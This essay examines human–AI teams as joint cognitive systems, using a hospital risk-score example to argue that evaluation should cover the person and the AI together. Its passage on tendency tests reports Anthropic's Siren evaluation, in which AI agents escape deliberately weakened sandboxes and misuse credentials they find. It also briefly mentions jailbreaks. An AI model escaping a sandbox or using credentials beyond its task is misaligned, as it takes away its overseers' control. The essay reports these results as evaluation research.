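# Human–AI teams as joint cognitive systems: what changes when safety analysis treats the person and the AI as one unit

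## Testing a model and testing a model with its user

Human–AI teaming is the study of people and AI systems that do a job together, such as a radiologist who reads scans with a diagnostic program. One tradition in the field began in the early 1980s, when Erik Hollnagel and David Woods started to argue for studying people and machines as a single "joint cognitive system" that pursues a goal and adjusts its actions to keep control. Both later helped to found resilience engineering, which studies how systems keep working when something happens that they weren't prepared for. Most AI safety evaluations, by contrast, test the model alone.

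A hospital ward shows how the two approaches can come apart. Suppose a program reads each patient's vital signs and scores the risk that the patient will deteriorate in the next twelve hours. In tests on past records the score is accurate. One night a nurse looks at a patient who is grey, sweating and confused, and then at a screen that rates the same patient as low risk. From the tests, the hospital knows roughly how often this will happen. It knows nothing about what the nurse will do next. (Researchers at Ohio State University have built an experiment around much the same situation.)

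Some invented numbers show how much depends on the nurse. Say that 40 patients in 1,000 will deteriorate, that the score flags 36 of them, and that nurses without the score would have caught 34. If the nurses act on every correct flag and also spot two of the four patients the score misses, the ward catches 38. If they dismiss one correct flag in six, because most flags turn out to be false alarms, and stop looking hard at patients without a flag, the ward catches 30. That is worse than having no score. In general,

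$$\text{share caught} = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

where $s$ is the share of deteriorating patients the score flags, $a$ is the share of those flags the nurses act on, and $b$ is the share of missed patients the nurses catch anyway. Both wards have $s = 0.9$. The first has $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, which gives 95%; the second has $a = 5/6$ and $b = 0$, which gives 75%. A test on past records measures $s$. It cannot measure $a$ or $b$, because there is no nurse in it.

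According to the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said at a June 2024 workshop that a good prediction in banking or medical care does not always lead to a good decision. Evaluating a model's score and evaluating the hospital ward that uses it involve different *units of analysis*. A unit of analysis is the thing whose behaviour someone describes, tests and judges. It can be a model, a person, a person and a model together, or a whole organisation.

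Ordinary practice treats the machine and the person as separate units, which we can call the tool-and-user picture. Engineers build the machine and test it against a specification, the employer trains the user, and if something still goes wrong, investigators attribute it to either a malfunction or human error. This works for a torque wrench. If the wrench holds its calibration in one workshop, it will hold it in another, so the maker can test it without knowing who will use it.

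The risk score fits the picture less well. In the ward that catches 30 patients, the program performs exactly as it did in testing, and the nurses are responding fairly sensibly to alarms that are usually false. An investigator who has to blame either the program or a nurse will probably write that a nurse failed to respond to an alert, recommend retraining the nurses, and leave the false alarms as they were.

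### What developers test today

*Model-centric safety evaluation* means testing an AI model's capabilities and tendencies without including its eventual users in what is tested. Developers use several kinds, and each informs a different decision.

The least expensive test is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions marked automatically. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) report in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* that Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models on benchmarks including BBQ, a multiple-choice test for social bias. Many of the results go straight to the training team, who use them to compare successive versions of a model and make adjustments. Before deciding on release, the company ran separate "assurance" evaluations with prompts the developers had not seen. This guards against test questions leaking into the training data, and against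 Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people optimise for it.

In red-teaming, testers try to provoke bad behaviour from the model, changing tactics as it responds. The results show developers where safeguards fail and how strict to make them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round these safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Anthropic still chose a temporarily wider safety margin because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities, and accepted that it would wrongly block more requests.

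Dangerous-capability tests assess what a model could do if the most dangerous people used it, for example whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The results place the model above or below a threshold that determines its safeguards. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had capabilities relevant to known chemical and biological weapons but not to novel ones, and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026), an outside nonprofit, assessed its ability to do AI research and found it substantially better than its predecessor on tasks with checkable results.

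Tests of tendency measure what a model does when nobody has told it to misbehave. They matter most for AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with software tools. Agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files and networks they can reach. Anthropic's Siren test gives Claude models routine tasks in sandboxes that the testers have weakened on purpose, with something outside that would help to finish the job. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases. What they do once outside is measured separately. The test has more than 1,700 scenarios, and *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the latest models misused the credentials or files within reach at a rate of 0.6 to 1.6%, compared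 with 25.8% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before deployment to decide which behaviours to address. It has also used the test to try out remedies, which cut reaching outside by up to 96%.

The scenarios are deliberately tempting, so the percentages are not rates for ordinary use. The comparison between models is still informative, and it can be done without a user, because an agent that takes a password it finds while running overnight does so whether or not its owner is careful.

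Some pre-release tests include people. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of experts work with the model on demanding scientific problems, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions unaided would take 15 working days. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. The time savings depend on estimates of what would have happened without the model, which people are not especially good at making. The exercise also informs a decision about weapons thresholds, so it considers the person as a possible source of danger, whereas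 the nurse is trying to prevent harm and the concern is whether the machine makes that harder.

### Hazards, and why a reliable part can be unsafe

In safety engineering, a *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions. On the ward, the hazard is a deteriorating patient whom nobody intends to examine before morning. The patient may hold out until then and come to no harm. This hazard requires a wrong score, a nurse who trusts it, and a round that is hours away, so neither the score nor the nurse creates it alone.

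Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) go further in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, arguing that all hazards are in the environment, so it makes sense to talk about safety only after specifying that environment. Both have worked for decades on the assurance of critical systems such as aircraft flight control. They use "safety" in the older engineering sense, which concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, while AI researchers use the word for a much wider range of harms.

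Reliability is different from safety. A component is reliable if it consistently meets its specification. It is safe in a given setting if using it there does not lead to harm. A component can have either property without the other. For example, a risk-scoring tool that crashes every other night is unreliable, but it may do little damage if the nurses have given up on it and check every patient by hand.

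Bloomfield and Rushby's eight steps for engineering a critical system include *verification*, which checks that the finished system meets its specification and safety requirements, and *requirements validation*, which checks that those requirements would actually remove or reduce the hazards. They say investigators have traced every accident of a modern aircraft to requirements validation or the steps that feed it, including hazard analysis, and none to verification. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down in response to a reading from a single sensor. The requirements did not address what would happen if that sensor failed, so even perfectly reliable code would have pushed the nose down.

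The aviation record applies only partly to AI. Aircraft makers can't neglect either step, but they know how to verify software, though the process is slow and expensive. As Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge, nobody yet knows how to show that a learned model will meet a specification in every circumstance. Component reliability, which aviation can largely take for granted, is therefore still an open problem in AI, and any solution has to include testing models by themselves. But the aviation record suggests that solving this problem would not eliminate the other kind of failure.

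A fairly reliable machine can still create a hazard through its effect on the person's attention. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite other evidence. Human-factors researchers call it an error of commission when a nurse gives a drug because the screen recommends it, despite contrary evidence in the patient's chart. It is an error of omission when a nurse walks past a grey, sweating patient because no alert has sounded. Relying on a machine that is nearly always right is often sensible, although the term "automation bias" and the tool-and-user picture both suggest a defect in the person. How much a nurse relies on the machine will depend on how often it has been right, what it displays and how many other patients are waiting. In the formula above, automation bias that leads to errors of omission lowers $b$, and testing on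 past records cannot reveal it.

### Where to draw the boundary

Bloomfield and Rushby, who described themselves as outsiders to AI research, presented their paper at a conference held by the UK government's AI Safety Institute in November 2024. They first asked "What is the system?" and argued that AI developers answer this too narrowly. The US aviation regulator, they pointed out, certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane. It expects general good practice in writing the software, but treats this as a matter of quality, like using decent metal. Much of what AI developers offer as assurance seemed to them to be of this general kind. A common cause of failure in complex systems, they said, is looking at the equipment, or in AI the algorithm, and leaving out the people and organisations that deliver the service.

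Bloomfield and Rushby concede much of the objection that the maker of a general-purpose model has no single environment to analyse. A flight-control program is installed in a known aeroplane with trained pilots, whereas a general-purpose model is used by hospitals, law firms, schoolchildren and people its maker will never hear of. The maker could assume the worst, with hostile users and catastrophic outcomes, which is roughly what dangerous-capability testing does. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this as plausible but object that nobody had explained how the particular worst cases were chosen. They would also leave the analysis of each setting to whoever builds the application, and ask model makers which general claims would help those builders most. For the risk score, much of the work would fall to the software vendor and the hospital, neither of which may have the staff to do it.

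People inside the AI companies had raised the same worry. Weidinger and colleagues wrote in 2024 that current methods "often centre the technological artefact and assess it in isolation". Testing a model this way can't show whether users believe its false statements or spot the errors, or whether that differs between groups of users. They proposed adding experiments with people and studies of effects on society to the benchmarks and red-teaming. At the June 2024 workshop, Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research observed that evaluation tends to focus on models rather than complete systems. She and Laura Weidinger warned that evaluators measure what is easy to measure, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford added that complex assessments are expensive. Ease and expense seem better explanations for leaving users out of evaluations than any considered view that users do not matter.

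Two years later, the boundary of what gets tested has moved less than they hoped. Anthropic now uses exercises like the one with the bacteriophage teams when it assesses a new model, but in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), Neumann and Singh still found that many evaluations focus on the underlying model or test each component separately. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, another company's classifier labels the result a mental health crisis, and the episode ends in a formal report. Each component may have passed its own test. Neumann and Singh want audits of the whole chain as well as tests of the model.

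These critics agree that the usual boundary is too narrow, but they would redraw it in different places. Neumann and Singh extend it mainly along the chain of software and suppliers, and Weidinger and colleagues extend it to users and then to society. Hollnagel and Woods drew theirs around the people and machines that have to keep a particular process under control, which on the ward means the nurse, the score and probably the colleagues who set the alarm threshold. A wider unit takes more work to study and gives results that are harder to apply to other hospitals, so analysts need a good reason to use it. Does treating the nurse and the score as one system reveal hazards that a test of the score would miss? Would it lead an analyst to design a different evaluation, and could that evaluation reverse the decision on whether to install the score? And if a patient dies after a wrong score, does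 judging the pair together change who is accountable, or does it spread the blame so widely that nobody is?

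## What a joint cognitive system is

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. A light on the control panel had gone out, which the operators took to mean that the valve was shut, but it meant only that the panel had sent the valve a signal to shut. The operators misread the state of the plant for more than two hours, during which they cut back the emergency water that the core needed. A better valve would have helped, and better training might have, but neither explains how competent people with a room full of working instruments could be so wrong about their own plant.

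Researchers in Europe had already been studying how people supervise automatic plant for some years. After the accident, Hollnagel and two colleagues worked through incident reports, interviews and simulator recordings from nuclear plants, looking for a common way to describe what operators do, as Sanderson recounts in *Understanding cognitive work* (2017). One of the colleagues was Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer. Automation was moving people from steering a plant to supervising it. According to Flach's *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'* (2017), Rasmussen worried that because no designer can foresee every situation, these supervisors would have to diagnose whatever the designers had missed and improvise a response.

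Woods, who worked at the research centre of the American reactor maker Westinghouse, began collaborating with Hollnagel in 1979. The new approach took its name from their 1983 paper, *Cognitive systems engineering* (reprinted as Hollnagel and Woods, 1999). In it, they reject the habit of taking a "man-machine system" apart as if it were a mechanism. They also point out that operators have a mental model of the machine, and that the machine likewise has an image of its operator built into it, which the designer must match to the real person. A hospital's risk score, for example, might be built around a nurse who has time to answer every alert.

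### The definitions

The 1983 paper defined a cognitive system as "an adaptive system which functions using knowledge about itself and the environment" to plan and change its actions. In a longer passage that Flach quotes, Hollnagel and Woods added that such a system's behaviour is goal-oriented and based on manipulating symbols. They considered people to be obviously cognitive systems and machines potentially so, and wrote that a man-machine system "regarded as a whole is definitely a cognitive system".

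Hollnagel and Woods set out the mature version in two books, both called *Joint Cognitive Systems*. Hollnagel was the main author of the 2005 volume on theory and Woods of the 2006 volume on cases, according to a review of both by Bade (2008), in *Cognitive systems*. By 2005 they had redefined a cognitive system as one that "can modify its behaviour on the basis of experience" and does so "to achieve specific anti-entropic ends". Entropy here means disorder, and a system with anti-entropic ends works against the drift towards disorder, for example by keeping a reactor from overheating or a sick patient's blood pressure from falling. In a short account of the field for Linköping University in Sweden, Hollnagel describes a cognitive system more plainly as one that performs in an orderly way because it can control what it does. Organisations, most animals and some machines count as cognitive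 systems.

The definition no longer mentions symbols or self-knowledge, so it makes no claim about what happens inside the system. An analyst can therefore apply it to a language model without settling whether the model understands anything. The analyst only has to establish whether the model adjusts what it does to keep something going as intended. The word "cognitive" is a little misleading because it suggests a theory of thinking.

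A *joint* cognitive system, in Hollnagel's words, is "two or more systems considered together", at least one of which is a cognitive system. Sanderson notes that Hollnagel and Woods allow the others to be physical objects or even rules, which they regard as social artefacts. A nurse with a paper chart is a joint cognitive system, as are two nurses, or a nurse with a standing instruction to call the doctor when blood pressure falls below some level. Baxter (2011) points out in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, a handbook entry from the University of St Andrews, that a single person with no artefact is not a joint cognitive system.

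Hollnagel and Woods identify a joint system by what it does rather than by its parts. If the hospital replaced its risk score with an experienced nurse who walked round every hour, the job of noticing deterioration would stay the same, so an analyst could compare the two arrangements directly. Conversely, a nurse who uses the same computer to check risk scores and to order dressings belongs to a different joint system for each task.

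Baxter writes that the boundary of a joint cognitive system depends on the system's purpose and the focus of the analysis, and that analysts should state the boundary explicitly. If they are asking why nobody examined a particular patient before morning, the system includes the nurse, the score, the doctor on call and the timing of the rounds. To explain why most alerts are false, they have to include whoever set the alarm threshold, and perhaps the vendor, but can leave out the doctor on call.

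Analysts can abuse the freedom to set the system's boundary according to the question they are asking. A vendor investigating a death could include the nurse and the screen, leave out the threshold, and recommend more training. Stating the boundary in advance lets others object to it, but doesn't prevent the abuse.

### Co-agency

Hollnagel and Woods proposed studying "co-agency", what a person and a machine accomplish together, rather than the interaction across the interface between them, which designers usually study. On the ward, a study of interaction might time how quickly nurses open an alert and check whether they understand the number. A study of co-agency would measure the time from the patient's first decline to treatment. A new screen could halve the time nurses take to open the alert without getting the patient treated any sooner, because the nurse still has to wait for a doctor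 who is in the operating theatre.

The interface still matters under co-agency, because shortening the interval means changing a particular part, and that part may be the screen. Co-agency determines which result counts as an improvement.

The 2005 book also distinguishes two ways an artefact can stand between a person and the world, a distinction Bade considers one of its most important analyses. An artefact can amplify the person's abilities, as a stethoscope does for a doctor listening to a chest. Or it can interpret, so that the person works from the artefact's representation of the process and loses touch with the process itself. Hollnagel and Woods wanted engineers to aim for amplification. They feared that operators who depend on the artefact's interpretation would end up with shallow knowledge tied to how the screen presents the process.

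This preference seems too strong as a general rule, because nobody can see a patient's risk over the next twelve hours by looking, and a radiologist can see a tumour only through a scanner. But it does help identify a change that a nurse might not notice. A nurse who examines every patient and then consults the score is using the software as an amplifier. If the nurse starts with the ranked list and visits only the top five patients, he or she is using the same software as an interpreter of the ward.

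### Woods's computer consultant

The most useful early application of this idea to AI is Woods's 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies*. At the time, the leading AI products were expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists. Woods described a hypothetical but typical one and asked what kind of joint system its designers had unintentionally built.

In a session with the imaginary consultant, the user starts the program, which decides what information it needs and asks for it. The program then offers a solution, such as a diagnosis or a list of diagnoses ranked by likelihood. The user may be able to ask for an explanation, which is usually a justification of the answer. Finally, the user accepts or overrides the solution.

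The designers have put their effort into the step between collecting the facts and acting on the result. Collecting and acting are difficult to automate, so the designers leave them to the user. In effect, Woods wrote, they "use the human as an interface between the machine and its environment". The person ends up gathering data for the machine and filtering out its bad answers.

Designers of the time judged such a program by whether its solutions were "usually" correct. That standard leaves out both of the person's jobs. Suppose two programs each get 90 cases in 100 right. The first makes absurd mistakes, and its users catch nine of the ten. The second makes plausible mistakes, and its users catch only two, so eight errors get through instead of one.

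Woods wrote in 1985 that researchers knew very little about how well people filter another decision-maker's solutions. Expertise presumably helps, but a user who only accepts or rejects answers may not keep it for long. Expertise also has limits. Naikar and colleagues (2023), in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, mention Go and chess grandmasters who could not tell, at least in time, whether a computer's move was brilliant or a blunder. The user could work out an independent answer and compare the two, but then the machine has saved no work. The user is also responsible for the outcome but has little practical power to do anything except accept or reject, a double bind that bears on who should take the blame.

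Woods quotes a complaint about software for laying out integrated circuits. The program connects nearly all the wires but leaves five for the engineer. The engineer doesn't know why the program put everything else where it did, and so has to think the whole problem through from the beginning.

When users resisted these systems, designers tended to treat acceptance as a separate problem that lay with the user. One remedy Woods found in the literature was to let doctors enter the facts they considered important, even if the program didn't use them. Woods thought resistance was very often a symptom of a bad division of work.

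Woods proposed instead to judge the person and the machine together, and to ask that the two do better than either could alone. He took his model of good advice from Alty and Coombs's studies of a university computing help desk. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for specific facts, thought for a while and announced a solution, often to a slightly different problem from the one the user had. In the better sessions, both sides knew part of the answer and shared control of the conversation while they worked out what the problem was. Woods concluded that a good machine adviser should be able to answer questions such as "What would happen if I did this?" and "What are the side effects?" Some researchers were already building programs that criticised a doctor's own plan rather than supplying one.

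A present-day chat assistant meets much of this specification. Suppose a junior doctor asks one about a patient with a fever and a rash. The doctor can volunteer any fact for the assistant to take into account, ask what would follow if the rash were a reaction to an antibiotic, or submit a treatment plan and ask for objections. Woods's complaint that the machine controls the conversation mostly no longer applies. But the doctor can also just ask for the diagnosis and copy it into the notes, which recreates the 1985 consultant. The same model can therefore belong to two quite different joint systems, depending on what the user asks of it.

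In both, the person still has to gather facts and filter the machine's answers. An assistant with access to the hospital's records can do some of the gathering, but if the patient went abroad last month and nobody wrote it down, the doctor has to ask. Filtering may have become harder, because fluent answers give fewer clues that something is wrong. A benchmark of medical questions hides this work, as the old standard did, because whoever wrote the questions has already collected the relevant facts and left out most of the irrelevant ones, and nobody has to decide whether to act on the answer.

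Similar ideas now appear in policy work. Vollbracht (2026), in *Processing, memory, and contextualisation as an analytical framework*, a report for the European Commission, argues that working with a language model redistributes thinking between person and machine. In this account, human work shifts to framing and allocating the task beforehand and evaluating the result afterwards. Vollbracht offers this as a vocabulary for analysis, not as a measurement. These roles are close to Woods's data gatherer and filter, though framing a task sounds like a more senior role than gathering data.

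### The substitution myth

Woods and other researchers in the tradition use "the substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over a human function without changing the rest of the work. The belief is natural because people talk this way when they buy a machine, saying, for example, that nurses used to spot deteriorating patients and now the software does.

On the ward, though, nurses did the spotting during other tasks, such as noticing that a patient looked grey while they were changing a drip or bringing a meal. Once the score is in use, the hospital may schedule fewer visits, which gives nurses fewer chances to notice. Someone also has to take on the new tasks of entering vital signs on time because the score depends on them, answering alerts, and recording a reason for overriding one. The hospital may not have planned for these changes in the nurses' work or trained anyone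 for them.

Lists of what people and machines each do best have long accompanied the myth. Paul Fitts and colleagues drew up the classic one in 1951, and researchers call the type MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". A designer uses the list to give each task to whichever side is stronger. Naikar and colleagues review the problems with this approach. People get the leftover tasks that no machine can handle, and they also have to watch the automation for hours in case it fails, which people do badly. Lisanne Bainbridge described such "ironies of automation" in 1983.

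The lists also assume that work divides into independent tasks and that abilities stay fixed. Naikar and colleagues describe a study of planners who scheduled military transport with a program that generated options. The options were usually obsolete by the time anyone could use them, because circumstances, including the commander's priorities, had changed. When the planners could adjust the program's settings and add their own options, they considered a wider range than they might have found unaided. Generating options was therefore a shared task that the lists could not assign to the planners or the program alone.

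Part of this evidence is out of date. Naikar and colleagues thought in 2023 that machines could rarely produce credible options by themselves in such settings, and AI systems have improved greatly since then. But even a more capable program would not have known about the commander's change of mind unless someone had told it. A list of the relative strengths of people and machines would now need revision every few months, and it would still leave out the problem with the schedule.

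Substitution sometimes works. Woods accepted that automating the decision is a viable answer when the problem with a job is a dangerous environment. If a machine takes over an entire job and nobody has to watch it, fix its mistakes or supply its data, no human work remains to be changed. The substitution myth is the assumption that this is the case, made without checking what work is left and who has to do it.

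### Distributed cognition, the extended mind and the AI teammate

Several neighbouring ideas also look beyond the individual head, and writers often run them together.

*Distributed cognition* comes from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation aboard a US Navy ship. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, summarises how the crew fixed the ship's position near land. Two sailors each sighted a landmark through a telescopic device and telephoned its bearing to a third, who logged it. A fourth drew the lines of sight on the chart, and the ship was where they crossed. Each sailor's step was trivial, but together the steps amounted to a computation that no one sailor carried out. Hutchins described the whole team and its instruments as a cognitive system.

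Hutchins studied a ship's crew by following information as it passed from the landmark to the telephone to the chart. Hollnagel and Woods would have asked whether the same crew could keep the ship off the rocks when fog hid one of the landmarks. Hutchins still treated cognition as computation, though in a larger unit than one person, whereas Hollnagel and Woods had given up describing internal computation by 2005 at the latest.

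The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for the *extended mind*, the thesis that an object outside the body is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking had it happened in the head. On this view, a nurse's handover notes might be part of the nurse's memory. The joint cognitive system is a choice about what to study, and it doesn't depend on this claim about where the mind ends. Blomberg draws on the philosopher Robert Rupert to make this distinction: someone who believes that all thinking happens inside the skull can still hold that understanding it requires studying the tools and surroundings it relies on.

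Studying a person and an AI as one system does not remove the need for constraints on the AI itself. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI has become part of the user's self, and that safety and alignment "cannot be achieved by constraining an external system", only by designing the person and the AI together. They cite work on joint cognitive systems in support. Their worry that people will hand over judgement without noticing is reasonable, but their conclusion does not follow from studying the pair. Aviation regulators look at a whole aeroplane with its crew and still require the engine to meet its own standard. Similarly, an AI agent that comes across an exposed password while its owner is asleep needs some constraint that does not depend on the owner's habits of thought.

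The *AI teammate* is a design metaphor that gave the field of human–AI teaming its name. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has objected to it because, as Xu (2025) reports in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, designers who set out to build a teammate may build systems that people cannot control. A teammate has its own judgement and some authority to act on it. People also expect a human colleague to share responsibility and to mention when something looks wrong, and software may do neither. Xu accepts the danger but still supports collaboration, provided that people lead and make the final decision. Xu also concedes that current AI falls short of an effective collaborator.

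Taken literally, the objection does not apply to joint cognitive systems, because the concept requires neither loyalty from the machine nor equality between the parts. A person using a paper chart is a joint cognitive system, though nobody considers the chart a colleague. In 1985 Woods compared the machine to a member of staff and put the human problem-solver in charge, which is roughly the arrangement Xu wants.

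However, the researchers' own language sometimes implies that the machine is a teammate. "Co-agency" suggests two agents. In 2004 Woods joined Gary Klein and others in listing what it would take to make automation a "team player". Bade cites a law of cooperative systems from the 2006 book, under which two parties are not cooperating if one of them does all the work. A designer could easily take from this work the metaphor that Shneiderman warns about. The safest course is to use the joint system to decide what to examine, and to decide separately, based on the evidence, how much authority the machine should have.

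### Which cases need a joint analysis

Hollnagel remarks that practically all activities in industrial societies involve joint cognitive systems. The definition covers even a nurse with a pencil, so it is of little use for sorting systems. Baxter writes that, in practice, researchers concentrate on joint systems with at least one of three features: getting a response takes more than a simple action, the user cannot fully predict what the artefact will do, or the user does not set the pace of events. These features are a better guide to when a joint analysis might be worth the extra work.

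A spelling checker in ordinary use has none of them. It underlines a word, and the writer looks at the word and clicks. The writer and the checker meet the definition of a joint cognitive system, but an analyst would learn almost everything worth knowing by testing the checker on a list of words. That changes if someone switches one setting so that the software corrects words silently, which makes it partly unpredictable. If it then replaces the name of a drug in a discharge letter with a similar name, whether the patient gets the wrong drug depends on whether the doctor rereads the letter and whether the pharmacist queries it. The analyst now has to study the software together with the people who handle the letter.

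If the hospital's risk score is a fixed formula, it is not a cognitive system, because it learns nothing and always gives the same output for the same inputs. The nurse and the score still form a joint cognitive system, because only one of them has to be a cognitive system, and the nurse is. They should also be studied together, because the patient gets worse at a pace that nobody on the ward sets. A researcher who runs the same formula over ten years of old records to count high-risk patients has no process to keep under control, so testing the formula alone is enough. Neither conclusion depends on how sophisticated the software is.

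A harder case is a patient at home with chest pain who asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital. All three features are present, but the patient has to do both jobs of Woods's user and is badly placed for either. Someone without medical training may not know to mention jaw pain, and has little to check the chatbot's answer against. Woods assumed that the user and the machine would each bring partial expertise, but this patient's expertise is mostly in how the pain feels.

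It is also less clear whose purpose defines the system. Hollnagel says that a joint system's purpose is often identical to that of its human part, but this patient may want reassurance more than an accurate answer, and the company may want a returning customer. The analyst has to choose which purpose to use. If the analyst wants to know whether people with heart attacks reach hospital in time, the system includes the patient, the chatbot, anyone else in the house and the emergency line. The developer controls only the chatbot, so understanding the hazard means analysing a much larger system than the developer can fix.

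An AI agent might work on a programming task overnight, with its owner checking the result only in the morning. When a command fails, the agent reads the error message and tries something else. It modifies its behaviour on the basis of experience in pursuit of a goal, so there is a good case for calling it a cognitive system under the 2005 definition. Together with its software tools, it forms a joint one. Bade confirms that the books count systems made only of machines as joint cognitive systems. The word "joint" therefore does not mean that a person is involved, and a company can't cite its joint cognitive system as proof of human oversight.

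Whether the owner belongs inside the boundary again depends on the question. If the question is whether the agent will use a password it finds at two in the morning, the right unit is the agent and its surroundings, because the owner can't intervene at that hour. Tests such as Anthropic's Siren, which tempts models to reach outside a weakened sandbox, examine roughly this question. If the question is why the password was within reach, or whether anyone would notice by morning, the analysis should include the owner and whoever manages access to the company's computers.

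### Is a pair too small?

Several of these examples already involve more than one person and one machine. Naikar and colleagues criticize most models of how people work with automation as "dyadic", meaning that the models assume one person using one machine, usually on one narrow task. Most studies of human–autonomy teaming have the same form. Naikar and colleagues' examples of complex work, pandemics and wildfires, involve many teams in different places with a large array of equipment.

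They criticize models of automation and teaming, and list the joint cognitive system among the remedies. The concept has always allowed for more than a pair. *Work with technology some fundamental issues*, the opening chapter of a book that Hollnagel co-edited, explains that "man" in the older phrase "man-machine system" means the team of people needed for the system to function, such as a group of air traffic controllers. Still, the criticism applies to much of the practice. Woods's diagram of the computer consultant shows one human, and most people picture an AI assistant as one user typing into a box.

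Naikar and colleagues also object to fixing the system's membership in advance. They cite field studies of aircraft carriers, where crews shift from a strict hierarchy to a flat, informal arrangement as conditions change, without anyone planning it. People step into each other's roles, sometimes without training for them. An analyst who studies only the official pairings will miss some of the ways things go wrong and some of the ways people prevent harm.

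A larger unit is harder to study. Sanderson explains that, in this tradition, researchers can't study the people, the tools and the demands of the work separately and add up the results. They need qualified people facing realistic problems with representative tools. This is hard to arrange for one nurse, and harder for a ward at night with its doctors and the team that maintains the software. So analysts will often settle for a pair, one person and the AI. That is reasonable when the person receives the AI's output and acts on it before anyone else could step in, as the patient at home may well do. On the ward, a pair leaves out the nurse in the next bay, who hears an alarm go unanswered and comes over to look.

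## How a joint system keeps and loses control

Hollnagel and Woods's account of control starts with a loop in which understanding directs action, the action and whatever else is happening produce an event, and the event changes the understanding. Suppose a nurse thinks a patient's blood pressure is low because he is dehydrated, and speeds up his drip. Half an hour later the pressure is still falling. Dehydration now looks less likely and internal bleeding more likely, so the nurse calls a surgeon.

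Hollnagel adapted this loop from the psychologist Ulric Neisser's 1976 description of perception. In a joint system, a machine can perform any step in the loop. For example, a monitor reports events, a risk score shapes how they are understood, and an automatic pump carries out the action. An error at any step carries over to the next.

### Feedback, anticipation and time

A joint system can correct an error after it appears (feedback) or act before it appears (anticipation). In *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model* (2001), Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues had teams run a simulated gas network in which customers' demand could change at any moment, and the operators found out only afterwards. An operator who relies on feedback lets in more gas once the pressure has dropped, while one who anticipates has already put gas into storage. Feedback works even if nobody knows why the pressure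 fell, but the correction comes late. Anticipation avoids that delay but depends on a forecast, and operators can learn only from feedback that the forecast was wrong.

In his slides *Human factors in control*, Hollnagel (2023) assigns anticipation to people and correction to machines. That division looks dated, because the ward's risk score exists to anticipate and a coding agent plans many steps ahead.

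Both kinds of control need time. Roughly, a system keeps up if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{available}}$$

where the time available runs until the next event that needs a response. If the left side is larger, the nurse is still dealing with the last problem when the next one arrives. Feedback also slows down as it moves up an organisation. Hollnagel (2024) points out that managers may wait months or years to learn whether a recommendation worked, and that the reports they get have passed through several people's interpretations. The nurse learns within the hour that an alarm was false, while the committee that set the threshold may not find out until next year.

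### Enough responses, and enough time to use them

More time doesn't help a system that has no suitable response. The cybernetician Ross Ashby expressed this in 1956 as the *law of requisite variety*. In Hollnagel's everyday version, a system loses control when something happens that it can't recognise or can't respond to.

The law also has a simple counting form. Suppose patients can get worse in twelve ways, and that any one treatment has a different result for each of them. A team with four treatments can then get the result it wants in at most four of the twelve cases. In general,

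$$V_{\text{outcomes}} \geq \frac{V_{\text{disturbances}}}{V_{\text{responses}}}$$

where $V$ is the number of different kinds. Here the team can't get below three kinds of outcome, and it wants only one.

James Watt's 1788 governor, which regulated the steam supply to an engine, had a wide enough range of responses because a steam engine behaves predictably. A hospital is much less predictable, and its procedures cover only what has already happened and what their writers could imagine. Adding a person to a machine adds responses only if the person can tell which one the situation calls for. An organisation can also reduce disturbances, for example by barring a coding agent from the payment system.

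Even people who have the right response often lack the time to use it properly. They can rarely both get the work done and do it with full care, so they keep balancing the two. Hollnagel calls this the *efficiency–thoroughness trade-off*. His slides give an example from air traffic control. A controller's standard message to an arriving flight takes 4.7 seconds, and the shortened version that controllers actually use takes 3.0. With 50 arrivals an hour and about 14 transmissions for each, a controller makes about 700 transmissions an hour. If they all took as long as the standard message, they would fill 55 minutes of every hour before any pilot had read anything back, compared with 35 minutes for the shortened version.

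The controller's shortcut makes the traffic manageable, but it may one day contribute to a misunderstanding. An investigator who then finds that the controller broke the rule will be right, but will have learned little about why the misunderstanding happened, because controllers break that rule all day.

### The four control modes

Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model, first published in 1993, describes how orderly a system's behaviour is at a given moment. Its four modes differ in how many goals the system pursues, how much time seems available, how the system picks its next action and how carefully it checks the results.

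| Mode | Time, as it feels | Basis for the next action | On the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
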